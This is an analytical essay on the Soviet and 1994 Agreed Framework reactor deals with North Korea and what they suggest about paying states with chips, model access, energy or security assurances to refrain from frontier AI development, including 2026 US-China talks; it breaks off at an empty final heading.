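# Paying States to Forgo Frontier AI: Lessons of the North Korean Reactor Bargains

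## The two North Korean reactor bargains

North Korea has twice accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for a promise of power reactors. In December 1985 it joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), and the Soviet Union agreed to build it a nuclear power plant. In October 1994 it stopped its plutonium programme under an agreement with the United States, which promised to arrange two reactors and a supply of fuel oil. Neither bargain produced a finished reactor. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and it tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

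The two cases are relevant to a newer idea, that a state or group of states might offer others computing power, access to AI models, energy or money if they refrain from developing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time). As in the Korean bargains, the payer would offer an inducement, meaning a benefit conditional on the recipient doing or forgoing something, in return for restraint. How far the Korean experience applies to AI depends on what each side promised, what it delivered, and when.

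### The treaty, the inspections and the reactors

The NPT is itself an exchange. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and to accept inspection. In return, they keep the right to civil nuclear technology, other members undertake to help them use it, and the nuclear-armed members promise to pursue disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna carries out the inspections, known as safeguards. It checks each state's declaration of its nuclear material, using measurements, seals, cameras and visits, to see whether the state is diverting any to weapons. Inspections begin only after a state brings a safeguards agreement with the agency into force, which it must do within 18 months of joining the treaty.

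A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enriching uranium means raising its share of the rare isotope that splits most easily, which is a difficult industrial process. Plutonium forms in any reactor that burns ordinary uranium fuel, because some of the uranium absorbs neutrons. A chemical plant can then extract the plutonium from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing.

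The type of reactor matters for both routes. A reactor has to slow its neutrons to keep the reaction going. Graphite does this while absorbing very few of them, so a graphite reactor can run on natural uranium. Ordinary or "light" water absorbs more, so a light-water reactor needs enriched fuel, which a country without an enrichment plant must buy abroad. Fuel normally stays in a light-water reactor for years, building up plutonium isotopes that complicate weapon design, and the operator has to shut the plant down to remove it. A graphite reactor is better suited to unloading fuel early, when the plutonium is purer. A light-water reactor is therefore less convenient for a weapons programme, though its plutonium is not useless for one.

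North Korea had uranium ore but no commercial enrichment, and it built graphite reactors. Hecker (2010) points out in *Lessons Learned from the North Korean Nuclear Crises* that this was a logical choice for an energy programme and also the best one for keeping a weapons option. Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited the North Korean plants several times. The design was essentially the one Britain used in the 1950s to make the plutonium for its first warheads, according to Fischer (1997) in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, an excerpt from the IAEA's official history.

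### The Soviet offer of 1985

The Soviet Union built North Korea a small research reactor at Yongbyon in the 1960s but refused its requests for a power plant throughout the 1970s. Relations warmed in 1984, and a Soviet planning delegation came to Pyongyang in February 1985. The Embassy of Hungary in North Korea (1985) reported that the two sides had practically reached a preliminary agreement. The Soviet Union would lend $2 billion, and North Korea would contribute another $2 billion. North Korea still wanted to pay 2 per cent interest, while the Soviets wanted 4 to 6. Soviet specialists would build the reactor and guide its operation for five years, and the Soviet Union would supply the enriched fuel for a time. North Korea accepted IAEA inspection of the plant. It wanted construction to take five years, but the Soviet experts expected 10 to 12. Premier Kang Song San told the delegation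 that the project had political as well as economic importance because South Korea already had a working nuclear plant.

North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985. Two weeks later, while Kang was in Moscow, the Soviet news agency Tass announced a joint venture to build the plant. The Los Angeles Times ran a Reuters report on the announcement under the headline *North Korean Premier Signs Kremlin Accord*.

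Most accounts treat membership as a condition for getting the reactors. Hecker writes without qualification that the Soviets would consider supplying them only if North Korea joined. Carrel-Billiard and Wing (2010) add "apparently", and Fischer calls the condition widely reported. The CIA's *North Korea-USSR* (1986), a secret memorandum written three months after North Korea joined, is the evidence closest in time, but its analysts were also inferring when they wrote that they "expect" accession was a condition. The Hungarian report, however, shows that Moscow settled the main terms ten months before North Korea joined, so membership was probably a condition for closing the deal rather than for opening talks.

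At first, joining the NPT imposed very little on North Korea. The CIA analysts noted that it refused to acknowledge publicly that it had joined. They called it a reluctant signatory whose energy needs had outweighed its wish to avoid limits on a future weapons option. The 18-month deadline for a safeguards agreement passed in June 1987 without one, and North Korea then attached political conditions to any agreement. In June 1990 the British minister William Waldegrave told the UK Parliament (1990) that North Korea was the only NPT member with significant nuclear facilities and no safeguards agreement. An agreement took effect nearly five years after the deadline. The agency's board approved the text in September 1991, the two parties signed it on 30 January 1992, and it entered into force on 10 April 1992, according to the IAEA's *Agreement of 30 January 1992* (1992).

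During the delay, North Korea advanced its plutonium program without inspection. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* dates the start-up of the first graphite reactor, with an electrical output of 5 megawatts (MW), to 1986. Work on the first of two much larger reactors began at about the same time, and work on a reprocessing plant began around 1987. By 1992, Hecker writes, North Korea had every piece of the plutonium fuel cycle in place, and the small reactor was making about 6 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb.

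The Soviet Union, which had made the offer, delivered even less. The two governments were still choosing a site in 1988, and the Soviet Union dissolved at the end of 1991 without having built anything. The first inspectors did not reach Yongbyon until May 1992.

Membership did become a burden once inspections began. North Korea declared less than 100 grams of separated plutonium, all from a single reprocessing run in 1990. Fischer recounts that the agency's analysis of the samples pointed to several runs, and so to undeclared plutonium, though nobody could tell whether it amounted to grams or kilograms. American satellite images showed two structures of the kind that usually hold nuclear waste, behind newly planted trees and other camouflage. North Korea refused access to them. In a paper it submitted to the NPT members at the United Nations (1995), it maintained that they were conventional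 military sites and that the agency had no right to inspect them.

### The Agreed Framework of 1994

That quarrel led to the second bargain. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT, then suspended the notice. In May 1994 it unloaded the small reactor's fuel so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct what the reactor had produced in earlier years. By Hecker's estimate, the fuel contained 20 to 30 kilograms of plutonium. The United States proposed sanctions, and North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war. In June, former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and came back with the outline of a deal.

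Reactors were an obvious thing to offer North Korea. According to the Nautilus Institute, a research group on Asian security, North Korean officials had already shown interest in light-water technology in June 1992, after the IAEA's head, Hans Blix, told them that their own reactors were outmoded and uneconomic. Robert Gallucci for the United States and Kang Sok Ju for North Korea signed the four-page *Agreed Framework* (1994) in Geneva on 21 October. The table follows the agreement's order and shows how far each part had progressed by the end of 2002, based mainly on the IAEA's chronology and the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*.

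| Clause | Commitment | State at the end of 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| I.1 Reactors | The United States arranges about 2,000 MW of light-water capacity through an international consortium, with a target date of 2003 | Builders had poured the first concrete on 7 August 2002 |
| I.2 Fuel oil | The United States arranges heavy oil for heating and electricity, rising to 500,000 tonnes a year, until the first reactor is ready | Deliveries ran until the consortium suspended them in November 2002 |
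| I.3 Freeze | North Korea stops its graphite reactors and related facilities within one month and lets the IAEA monitor them | In force until December 2002 |
| I.3 Dismantlement | North Korea finishes taking these facilities apart when the reactor project is complete | Not reached |
| I.3 Spent fuel | Both sides find a way to store the small reactor's fuel and dispose of it without reprocessing in North Korea | Sealed in containers with US money between 1996 and 2000; still in North Korea |
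| II Relations | Both sides reduce barriers to trade and investment within three months, open liaison offices, and later exchange ambassadors | US sanctions eased slightly in January 1995 and more broadly in June 2000; no ambassadors |
| III.1 Assurance | The United States gives formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons by the United States | Joint statement of October 2000 disclaiming "hostile intent"; in dispute from 2002 |
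| III.2–3 The two Koreas | North Korea takes steps to carry out its 1992 denuclearisation declaration with South Korea, and talks to the South | In dispute from October 2002 |
| IV Inspection | North Korea stays in the NPT, admits routine inspection of sites outside the freeze once a supply contract exists, and complies fully with its safeguards agreement before key nuclear components arrive | Full compliance not reached; first key components due in mid-2005 |

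The freeze came first, then full inspection, and the reactors last. North Korea also made the firmer promise. It "will freeze" its plants within a month, whereas the United States "will undertake to make arrangements" for reactors by a "target date" and make "best efforts" toward a supply contract within six months. Some terms never became public. Mansourov (1995) mentions two pages of confidential minutes alongside the four published pages.

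The published clause on the nuclear assurance contains no condition, but US officials' talking points at the time described a pledge not to use nuclear weapons against North Korea as long as it remained a member of the NPT in good standing. The officials also presented the pledge as similar to what the United States had given other treaty members, which made it a smaller concession than North Korea could read into the text.

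To build the reactors, the United States, Japan and South Korea founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) on 9 March 1995. Other governments and the European Union joined later. Washington led the consortium, but its allies paid for most of the construction. Fischer gives an early estimate of $4 billion for two 1,000 MW reactors, more than half of it from South Korea. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the expected cost by 1999 was $4.6 billion, of which South Korea was to provide $3.2 billion and Japan $1 billion. The United States contributed the most toward the oil.

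American critics thought North Korea had much the better deal, since it was receiving modern reactors, oil and progress toward recognition for stopping work it should never have started. Supporters replied that North Korea would lose every benefit if it broke the agreement, and that light-water reactors would leave it dependent on foreign fuel for much of its electricity. Fischer records both positions and adds that no one seemed able to offer a credible alternative. He thinks the United States had decided it could live with not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already separated, as long as it separated no more.

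### What the freeze achieved

North Korea announced the freeze on 1 November 1994 and lifted it on 13 December 2002. The freeze covered five facilities: the 5 MW reactor, the reprocessing plant and the fuel fabrication plant at Yongbyon, a 50 MW reactor under construction there, and a 200 MW reactor under construction at Taechon. The IAEA kept inspectors at Yongbyon continuously to verify the freeze. During those eight years, the 5 MW reactor made no plutonium, the reprocessing plant extracted none, and the fuel North Korea had unloaded in 1994 stayed in its storage pool.

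Two published estimates suggest how much this prevented. Thomas Hubbard, a former US ambassador to South Korea, concluded in 2003 that North Korea could have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by that year without the agreement, according to the Arms Control Association. In 2010, Hecker wrote that North Korea could by then have had 100 or more weapons with the plants it had or was about to complete in the early 1990s. He estimated that it actually had enough plutonium for four to eight weapons.

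The figure of a hundred weapons depends heavily on the two reactors that North Korea had not finished. At 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, the small reactor would have produced 48 kilograms in eight years, enough for about eight bombs. The fuel already in storage would have added perhaps three to five. The 50 MW reactor, due for completion in 1995, would have added more. Fischer estimates its output at 40 to 50 kilograms a year, enough for five to ten warheads. Seven years of production, up to the end of 2002, would have been enough for 35 to 70 weapons, and the reactor at Taechon would have had to supply the rest of the hundred.

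It is doubtful that North Korea could have completed and run both plants on time. Hecker himself describes a decade in which the country lost its Soviet-bloc aid and natural disasters decimated its industry, so the figure of a hundred weapons is better read as an upper limit. The bargain's clearer achievement was to stop production at the small reactor and the reprocessing plant for eight years, which prevented enough output for about a dozen bombs.

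Some of the agreement's effects outlasted it. North Korea never finished either of the larger reactors. Hecker reports that equipment in the fuel fabrication plant corroded so badly during the freeze that the plant was only partly usable afterwards. After the restart in 2003, the country was back to one small reactor, which produced about a bomb's worth of plutonium a year.

The freeze let North Korea keep whatever plutonium it had separated before 1992, which the CIA put at one or two weapons' worth and independent estimates put at anywhere from under 2 to 10 kilograms. North Korea also kept developing missiles, firing a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998, and explored uranium enrichment at sites that nobody was monitoring. The IAEA held 17 rounds of technical talks on how much plutonium North Korea had made in the past, the question that had started the crisis, but made no progress on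 the key issues.

### From the October meeting to the first test

President George W. Bush took office in January 2001, and many in his administration opposed the agreement. It still ran for almost two more years, and an internal US review in June 2001 recommended carrying it out better rather than abandoning it. The breakdown took about three months.

In early October 2002 Assistant Secretary of State James Kelly met North Korean officials in Pyongyang and confronted them with American intelligence about enrichment. On 16 October Washington announced that the North Koreans had acknowledged a programme to enrich uranium for weapons. The IAEA faxed North Korea requests for information on 17 and 18 October and got no reply. KEDO's board decided on 14 November to suspend oil shipments, starting with December's. On 29 November the IAEA's board called on North Korea to respond and cooperate, but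 North Korea's foreign minister rejected the resolution as unfair.

On 12 December North Korea told the agency that it would lift the freeze the next day, citing the suspension of oil shipments. Its technicians began cutting seals and disabling cameras on 22 December. Five days later the government ordered the inspectors out, and they had left by the end of the year.

North Korea announced on 10 January 2003 that it was withdrawing from the NPT, effective the next day, although the treaty calls for three months' notice. It argued that it had already served that notice in 1993, when it suspended an earlier withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. The other members never issued an agreed statement on the point, and the IAEA still listed the 1992 safeguards agreement on its country sheet in March 2026. In February 2003 the agency's board referred the case to the UN Security Council,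 which in April expressed its "concern".

North Korea restarted the small reactor that year and began reprocessing spent fuel. In January 2004 it showed Hecker around Yongbyon and let him hold nearly half a pound of plutonium in a sealed glass jar, so that he would tell Washington that North Korea had a deterrent.

The reactor project outlived the bargain by several years. KEDO did not suspend construction until 1 December 2003. That October, the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that the site had 2,000 modern apartments for the workers, a golf driving range, a sauna and three houses of worship around the unfinished reactors. KEDO withdrew its last workers in January 2006 and ended the project on 31 May.

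By then the diplomacy had moved to the Six Party Talks, which brought in China, Russia, Japan and South Korea. At the talks in September 2005, North Korea pledged to abandon its nuclear programme in exchange for economic aid and security guarantees. It carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006. Hecker puts the yield at slightly under 1 kiloton, compared with about 21 for the Nagasaki bomb, and regards the test as only partly successful. A second test, in May 2009, yielded an estimated 2 to 4 kilotons and removed the remaining doubt that North Korea could build a bomb.

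### The dispute over fault

In the American account, North Korea broke the agreement by cheating. The United States, Japan, South Korea and KEDO held that the enrichment programme violated four commitments: the Agreed Framework, the NPT, the safeguards agreement and the 1992 declaration with South Korea. Enrichment was a second route to a bomb, outside the plants that North Korea was being compensated for closing. North Korea had also blocked scrutiny of its nuclear past. The IAEA needed three to four years to verify North Korea's 1992 declaration of nuclear material, and North Korea would not even discuss a plan for that work. When KEDO ended the reactor project, it cited North Korea's "continued and extended failure" to take the steps that the supply agreement required.

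North Korea argued that the United States had broken the agreement by being hostile and failing to meet its commitments. Oil deliveries stopped before North Korea ended its freeze. The reactors due in 2003 were years from completion, and the two countries had not normalized relations, which Pyongyang regarded as the heart of the pact. The American nuclear assurance also looked empty. In January 2002 Bush placed North Korea in an "axis of evil", and a leaked version of that month's Nuclear Posture Review listed it among the countries against which the United States should be ready to use nuclear weapons. A strategy paper that September stressed pre-emptive attack on states developing weapons of mass destruction and mentioned North Korea by name. Pyongyang concluded that Washington was following a hostile policy meant "to stifle the DPRK".

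Each side has a stronger complaint and a weaker one. The freeze clause covers graphite reactors and "related facilities" but does not mention enrichment. Clause III.2 bans enrichment indirectly, through the 1992 declaration, which forbids either Korea to possess enrichment plants. Washington therefore had a good case that North Korea was violating the agreement, but a poor one that it had broken the freeze, because the five frozen plants stayed shut until after the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea's complaint about late reactors is weak because the agreement gave only a "target date". Its complaint about relations is better founded. The two sides had agreed to lower barriers to trade and investment within three months. Washington met that deadline in January 1995 with only a limited easing of sanctions, and did not relax them more broadly until June 2000. Congress also failed to fund key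 provisions of the pact, and Hecker writes that the United States fell behind on its commitments almost from the beginning.

North Korea was working on enrichment before KEDO cut off the oil, but that did not oblige the United States to end the arrangement. The Arms Control Association faults the Bush administration for failing to demand a halt to enrichment while keeping the plutonium frozen. John Bolton, then an under-secretary of state and an opponent of the agreement, later called the intelligence on enrichment "the hammer I had been looking for". 38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026) disputes what it treats as the standard explanation for the North Korean bomb, American policy failure. On the Agreed Framework itself, the record supports blaming both sides, because North Korea violated the agreement first by pursuing enrichment, and the United States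 and its partners then stopped paying for a freeze that was still in force.

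## What states could be offered for AI restraint

A state paid for AI restraint would commit not to train AI systems above an agreed level, or to stop training them. Several researchers have worked out what the leading AI powers could share with other countries. But most of their schemes ask the recipient to regulate AI or admit inspectors, which is less than North Korea accepted when it shut its reactor.

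### Payments, sales, aid and threats

A transfer counts as a payment for restraint only if the recipient gains something it would not otherwise have and the payer makes that gain depend on restraint. Ordinary exports do not meet the second requirement. In August 2025 the Trump administration let the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD resume selling advanced AI chips to China, provided that 15 per cent of the revenue went to the US Treasury, as Bauerle Danzman recounts in *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026). That condition did not restrict what Chinese companies could train with the chips. In December the administration also approved sales of Nvidia's more capable H200. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, observed that month that Trump did not seem to have received anything from China in return.

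Much of the writing on sharing AI's benefits concerns aid. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. Some advocates want faster growth in poorer countries, while others want those countries to be able to develop AI on their own terms. Neither aim requires the recipient to give anything up, and the second can work against restraint because it means supplying resources that a country could use to build its own systems.

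The GovAI report also describes a geopolitical motive for sharing benefits. A state that hosts leading AI companies may do so to win partners, enforce export controls or bring other countries into an international safety regime. The sharing then becomes a payment, as long as the state actually withholds the benefits from countries that do not comply.

A state could be offered relief from a threat. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) assumes that China will reject any deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, and concludes that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Under such a deal, China would gain American restraint and escape the throttling, but it would not receive a new benefit like the fuel oil given to North Korea.

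Payments and threats are harder to tell apart when the benefit is relief from a restriction. The United States has barred exports of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022. If Washington lifted part of that ban in return for restraint, China would be better off than it is today, so the relief would be a payment. Washington made a similar offer in the 1994 agreement, when it promised to ease its sanctions as well as to arrange reactors. But if Washington imposed a new ban in order to trade it away later, allowing the same chips to be shipped would only end a threat. The recipient may well disagree about which it is facing, because it can regard the original restriction as illegitimate.

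### What the main proposals offer and ask

Dennis and colleagues describe three kinds of benefits a state could share. The first is the inputs to AI development, meaning computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. The second is access to finished systems, through applications, programming interfaces that let other software call on a model, or open-source releases. The third is the proceeds, such as a portion of company profits or tax revenue. Dennis and colleagues suggest tying these benefits to compliance with safety protocols, which they expect could also ease the pressure to race.

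Dennis and colleagues see several obstacles to sharing AI's benefits. Market forces may spread the benefits anyway, the parties' interests may conflict too much for a deal, and wider access may put dangerous capabilities in more hands. Leading states may also refuse to share what gives them an advantage. A powerful state could also use the benefits to push a weaker one into policies against its interests. They note that this looks bad to those who care about self-determination but may appeal to a state pursuing geopolitical aims. A payment for restraint brings these views into direct conflict, because its purpose is to get a country to give up something it would otherwise be free to do.

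Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (Lawfare, 2024) proposes a coalition of states, probably led by the United States. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems, and cooperate to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. The shared benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation. The name recalls "Atoms for Peace", the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civil nuclear technology. Members of O'Keefe's coalition would accept rules on how they develop AI but would not have to give up developing it.

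In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a system modelled on the nuclear regime. States would join mainly for access to chips. An International AI Agency would promote research and benefit-sharing while checking compliance with safeguards, as the IAEA combines assistance with inspection. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, the counterpart of the NPT, states could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. Enforcement would begin with a registry of chips, each with its own identifier, followed by checks on who holds them, random audits, and later some control features in the chips themselves.

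Belfield argues that suppliers could enforce such a condition because so few companies make the necessary equipment. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 for each good overseen by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an export-control body. His argument depends on more compute continuing to produce better AI. He concedes that the design would be much less appealing if training methods became far more efficient, or if developers learned to spread training across many small sites.

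His agreement is hard to classify as either a payment or a threat, because its effect depends on a state's current access to advanced chips. Most states can buy some today, so a rule that stops sales to uncertified states would take something away from them. A state already under export controls, such as China, could gain from certification.

The proposal requiring the most restraint offers the least material benefit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, drafted a pact that the United States and China would lead jointly. It would cap the size of training runs and prohibit research that advances toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Members could keep using existing, safe AI applications. Under this form of reciprocal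 arms control, their main gain would be the assurance, through chip tracking and checks on chip use, that the other members had stopped too.

The closest match to the Korean bargains would be a large material benefit in exchange for a promise to stop training, but that is not the central idea of any of these schemes. O'Keefe and Belfield propose offering technology in return for regulation, while MIRI proposes offering mutual safety in return for a halt.

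### What the payer would hand over

The benefits differ in what the recipient could do with them. The table sorts them by what the recipient would receive. The North Korean reactor bargains are still the best-developed model for energy and security assurances.

| Benefit | Where the idea comes from | Likely recipient | What the payer would ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Belfield; Dennis and colleagues | Any state that imports advanced chips | Certified regulation of frontier training |
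| Model access | Dennis and colleagues | Mainly poorer countries and partners | Compliance with safety protocols |
| Model weights | Dennis and colleagues, as open-source release | Anyone, once public | Nothing enforceable after release |
| Money | Dennis and colleagues | Mainly poorer countries | Nothing if it is aid; safety compliance if it is a payment |
| Energy | The reactors and fuel oil of 1994 | States short of electricity | No large training runs |
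| Security assurances | The nuclear assurance of 1994 | A rival or an exposed ally | An end to high-risk development |
| A share in decisions | Belfield's joint project | US allies at first, adversaries later | Frontier training moves into the joint project |

Offering compute as a reward has the same weakness as offering reactors. The chips that run existing models can also train new ones, so a large shipment given in exchange for restraint would also give the state the means to break its promise. In 1994, negotiators dealt with this problem by choosing a type of reactor less convenient for making weapons plutonium. A payer could similarly keep the chips in its own data centres and rent out time on them, or supply hardware that runs finished models but blocks large training runs.

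Model access avoids that problem, but Dennis and colleagues observe that people in most countries can already use ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta's Llama models. A payer would therefore have to offer systems that it keeps off the general market, or much better terms. To reduce the risk, it could supply a specialised medical model instead of a general one, or a model a generation or more behind its best. It could also filter the answers, limit the speed, or cap the number of copies running at once. Because the model stays on the payer's servers, the payer can end the service, which makes the offer less valuable to the recipient.

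Governments have begun to treat access to AI models as something they can grant or refuse. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic, an American AI company, to bar foreign nationals from using two of its most powerful models, and later lifted the restriction, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. A government would need this kind of control over private companies to promise a state exclusive access to a model in return for restraint. Otherwise the model's owner could sell access to anybody.

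A state that receives model weights can keep them indefinitely, and can run and alter its copy. Chinese companies already publish the weights of many strong models for free, so a payer would have to offer better ones. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a draft rule that would restrict exports of core technology, including weights, for some of the largest and highest-ranking Chinese models. Open-source technology already in the public domain would be exempt. If the rule takes effect, China could approve a transfer to one country and refuse it to another, which would put it in a better position to act as a payer itself.

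Dennis and colleagues list cash transfers, shares in AI companies and a global development fund as possible financial benefits. Cash is useful to any government and does not by itself help anyone train a model, although a government can spend it on chips. The value of company shares depends on the success of the payer's AI industry, so a recipient would have a reason not to undercut that industry. It would also have a reason to want the payer to keep developing AI at full speed, which is a drawback if the aim is for everyone to slow down.

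An offer of energy would most closely resemble the one made to North Korea. A payer could build power stations, modernise a grid or supply fuel, which would benefit the whole population. But electricity is also one of the main inputs to frontier AI. Belfield estimates that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need a data centre drawing 5 gigawatts. The reactors promised to North Korea would have supplied about 2 gigawatts, too little for that run but enough for a smaller one. Supplying electricity would therefore aid AI development less directly than supplying chips, and a recipient without advanced chips could not use it to train a frontier model.

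Security assurances range from a promise not to attack to a promise of defence. In an AI bargain, a leading state could also share defensive tools, such as better protection against cyberattacks or biological weapons, if the other state stopped high-risk AI development and stopped trying to steal the leading state's model weights. It could also promise not to build certain offensive AI capabilities. Unlike money or electricity, such a promise directly addresses the concern of a state that mainly fears a rival's AI.

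A share in decisions could range from a place in joint safety research, or the right to add tests before a model's release, to a vote on whether to train or deploy the most capable systems. Belfield goes furthest toward such a vote with his American-led public-private partnership, in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training together at highly secure facilities. He envisages a pilot, then larger investment, then the absorption of the remaining separate projects, and finally agreements with adversaries. An ally that joined would give up a separate programme in return for a role in a common one, which is the part of his plan that most resembles a trade for restraint.

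### Sharing benefits and sharing power

Benefit-sharing gives the recipient gains that leave relative power largely unchanged, such as a grant for hospitals or filtered access to an older model. Power-sharing gives it technology or decision rights that change who would win a dispute, such as unmonitored use of the payer's best model, offensive military technology or a veto over deployment.

Whether an offer shares benefits or power can depend on its size. Financial aid is usually benefit-sharing, but a very large and irrevocable transfer would strengthen the recipient just as a weapons shipment would. A board seat confers power only if it carries a binding vote. The effect of an offer also depends on what the recipient already has, so a thousand chips would make little difference to China but a large one to a country that had none.

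The 1994 offer was mostly benefit-sharing, since North Korea was to gain electricity and give up potential military power. That exchange would be harder to repeat with a state that has more to give up. If China closed its frontier AI programme at the request of the United States, it would lose an asset that both governments regard as decisive for their future standing. Money and older models would be a poor substitute, and the United States might later stop paying while keeping its own systems. Power-sharing could partly address that concern by giving China something of comparable weight, but it would shrink the United States' lead and possibly create a more dangerous rival.

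How stark this choice is depends on why the payer wants restraint. If it wants to stay ahead, any gain in the recipient's power works against that aim. If it mainly fears an accident with advanced AI, or a race that leads both sides to cut corners on safety, it could accept a smaller lead in return for slower development everywhere. Supporters of benefit-sharing often argue that it serves both purposes by securing an American lead that could then be used for extra safety work. A rival has little reason to accept that bargain as it stands, because it would be taking payment to stay behind.

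### Which states have restraint to sell

A rival at the frontier has the most restraint to offer. Dennis and colleagues counted the United States and China as the main frontier AI states in January 2025. Restraint by either would change the pace of the whole field, so it would be worth a high price. But each is rich enough to do without the other's money. Either could badly want advanced technology, security or influence over the other's plans, but these belong more to power-sharing than to payment.

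Some middle powers could start a frontier programme or expand a small one. Dennis and colleagues name France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, whose companies were pursuing frontier capabilities and might eventually bring those countries into the leading group. Such states have a real option to give up, but it is expensive and its value is uncertain. Chips, privileged access and a role in a joint project might be a good exchange for it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), writing in May on how to replace the Biden administration's chip export rules, recommended keeping country tiers, treating partners such as India, Israel and Poland better, and using chips as leverage. That would give Washington some of the tools for such an exchange. But paying states that might start a programme also gives them a reason to look as if they will.

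Most countries have no prospect of a frontier programme. Belfield projects that the largest training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and need hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment. A government that could never raise such sums gives up nothing by promising not to train a frontier model, so paying for that promise would gain the payer nothing. Benefits for these countries are aid, and there are good reasons to give it without calling it a purchase of restraint.

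A payer could reward countries that have no AI programme of their own for refusing to host large foreign training runs or for stopping chip smuggling. A company can train a model on rented chips in another country, and American rules of November 2026 reflect this. They require a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and US approval before overseas data centres give Chinese firms large amounts of computing power, as Stan (2026) reports in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*. Help in restraining others is easier to value than a country's promise about a programme it does not have.

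North Korea moved between these positions while the bargaining went on. In 1985 it resembled a middle power considering frontier AI. By 1994 its programme was far more advanced, so it could demand more in return for restraint. A similar shift could happen faster in AI if training becomes cheaper, because countries that now have no prospect of a programme could then hope to build one.

### The US-China talks in late 2026

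The United States and China have discussed AI at the highest level several times in 2026, but the reported results include no trade of benefits for restraint. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to start new talks on AI safety at their May summit in Beijing. At the White House in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

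Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, described the planned dialogue on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, and he said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for incident alerts. These measures could reduce accidents and misunderstandings, but they would not limit how large a system either country trains.

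Before the September summit, China's clearest request was for looser export controls on chips, while the American requests concerned AI-directed cyberattacks, the sharing of threat information and the copying of American models, according to Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, a commentator's newsletter that draws partly on Nikkei and Reuters reports. A negotiator could in principle have offered chips in exchange for Chinese commitments on AI, but meaningful concessions on chips were unlikely, according to the newsletter.

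Instead, chips have become part of the trade truce. Stan describes an unwritten bargain under which Washington holds off on new technology curbs and China keeps exporting critical minerals to the United States. The restraint in that exchange is American and concerns export policy. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department published its new rules on chips and remote computing. China's foreign ministry replied that they ran "counter to the consensus reached between the two sides" and promised necessary measures in response.

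Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump's opening remarks covered energy shipments, Iran, trade and American farmers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Chinese account of the talks mentioned greater cooperation on AI, and Washington did not immediately publish its own account, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

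Bessent kept that agreement separate from the contest over chips, saying that competition between the two countries would not affect it and that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He also argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. A government that thinks this way will see its best chips as part of its defence and will be reluctant to offer them as payment.

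It is also unclear how much China would give for the chips on offer. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200 as the country tried to build its own supply. The Carnegie Endowment noted in December 2025 that Beijing had signalled it would make customers keep using products from Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, and let foreign chips fill the gaps. Beijing has still asked for looser controls, which would make sense if it lacks the most advanced hardware but not the second tier. In that case, offering H200s would win very little restraint from China, and offering the best chips would be power-sharing.

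The larger difficulty is that neither Washington nor Beijing has shown much interest in restraint at any price. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for American laboratories to slow frontier development, both governments rejected the idea, according to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer, a China technology analyst, says there that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but does not accept that its own progress is the problem. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) reports that neither country trusts the other's motives or wants to slow down. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, and the trade truce is due to expire on 10 January 2027.

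## Benefits that arrive after the restraint

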